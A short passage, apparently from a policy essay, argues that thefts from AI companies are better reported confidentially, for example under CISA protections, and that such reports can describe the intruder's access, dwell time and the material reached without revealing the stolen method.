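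Publicly announcing a theft can encourage other thieves and confirm to a buyer that the stolen material is genuine. Confidential reporting would avoid much of this, and CISA can already protect some voluntary reports from public disclosure. A report could leave out the stolen method and describe how the intruder got in, how long they stayed and what kind of material they reached, which is what another AI company would need to check its own systems.
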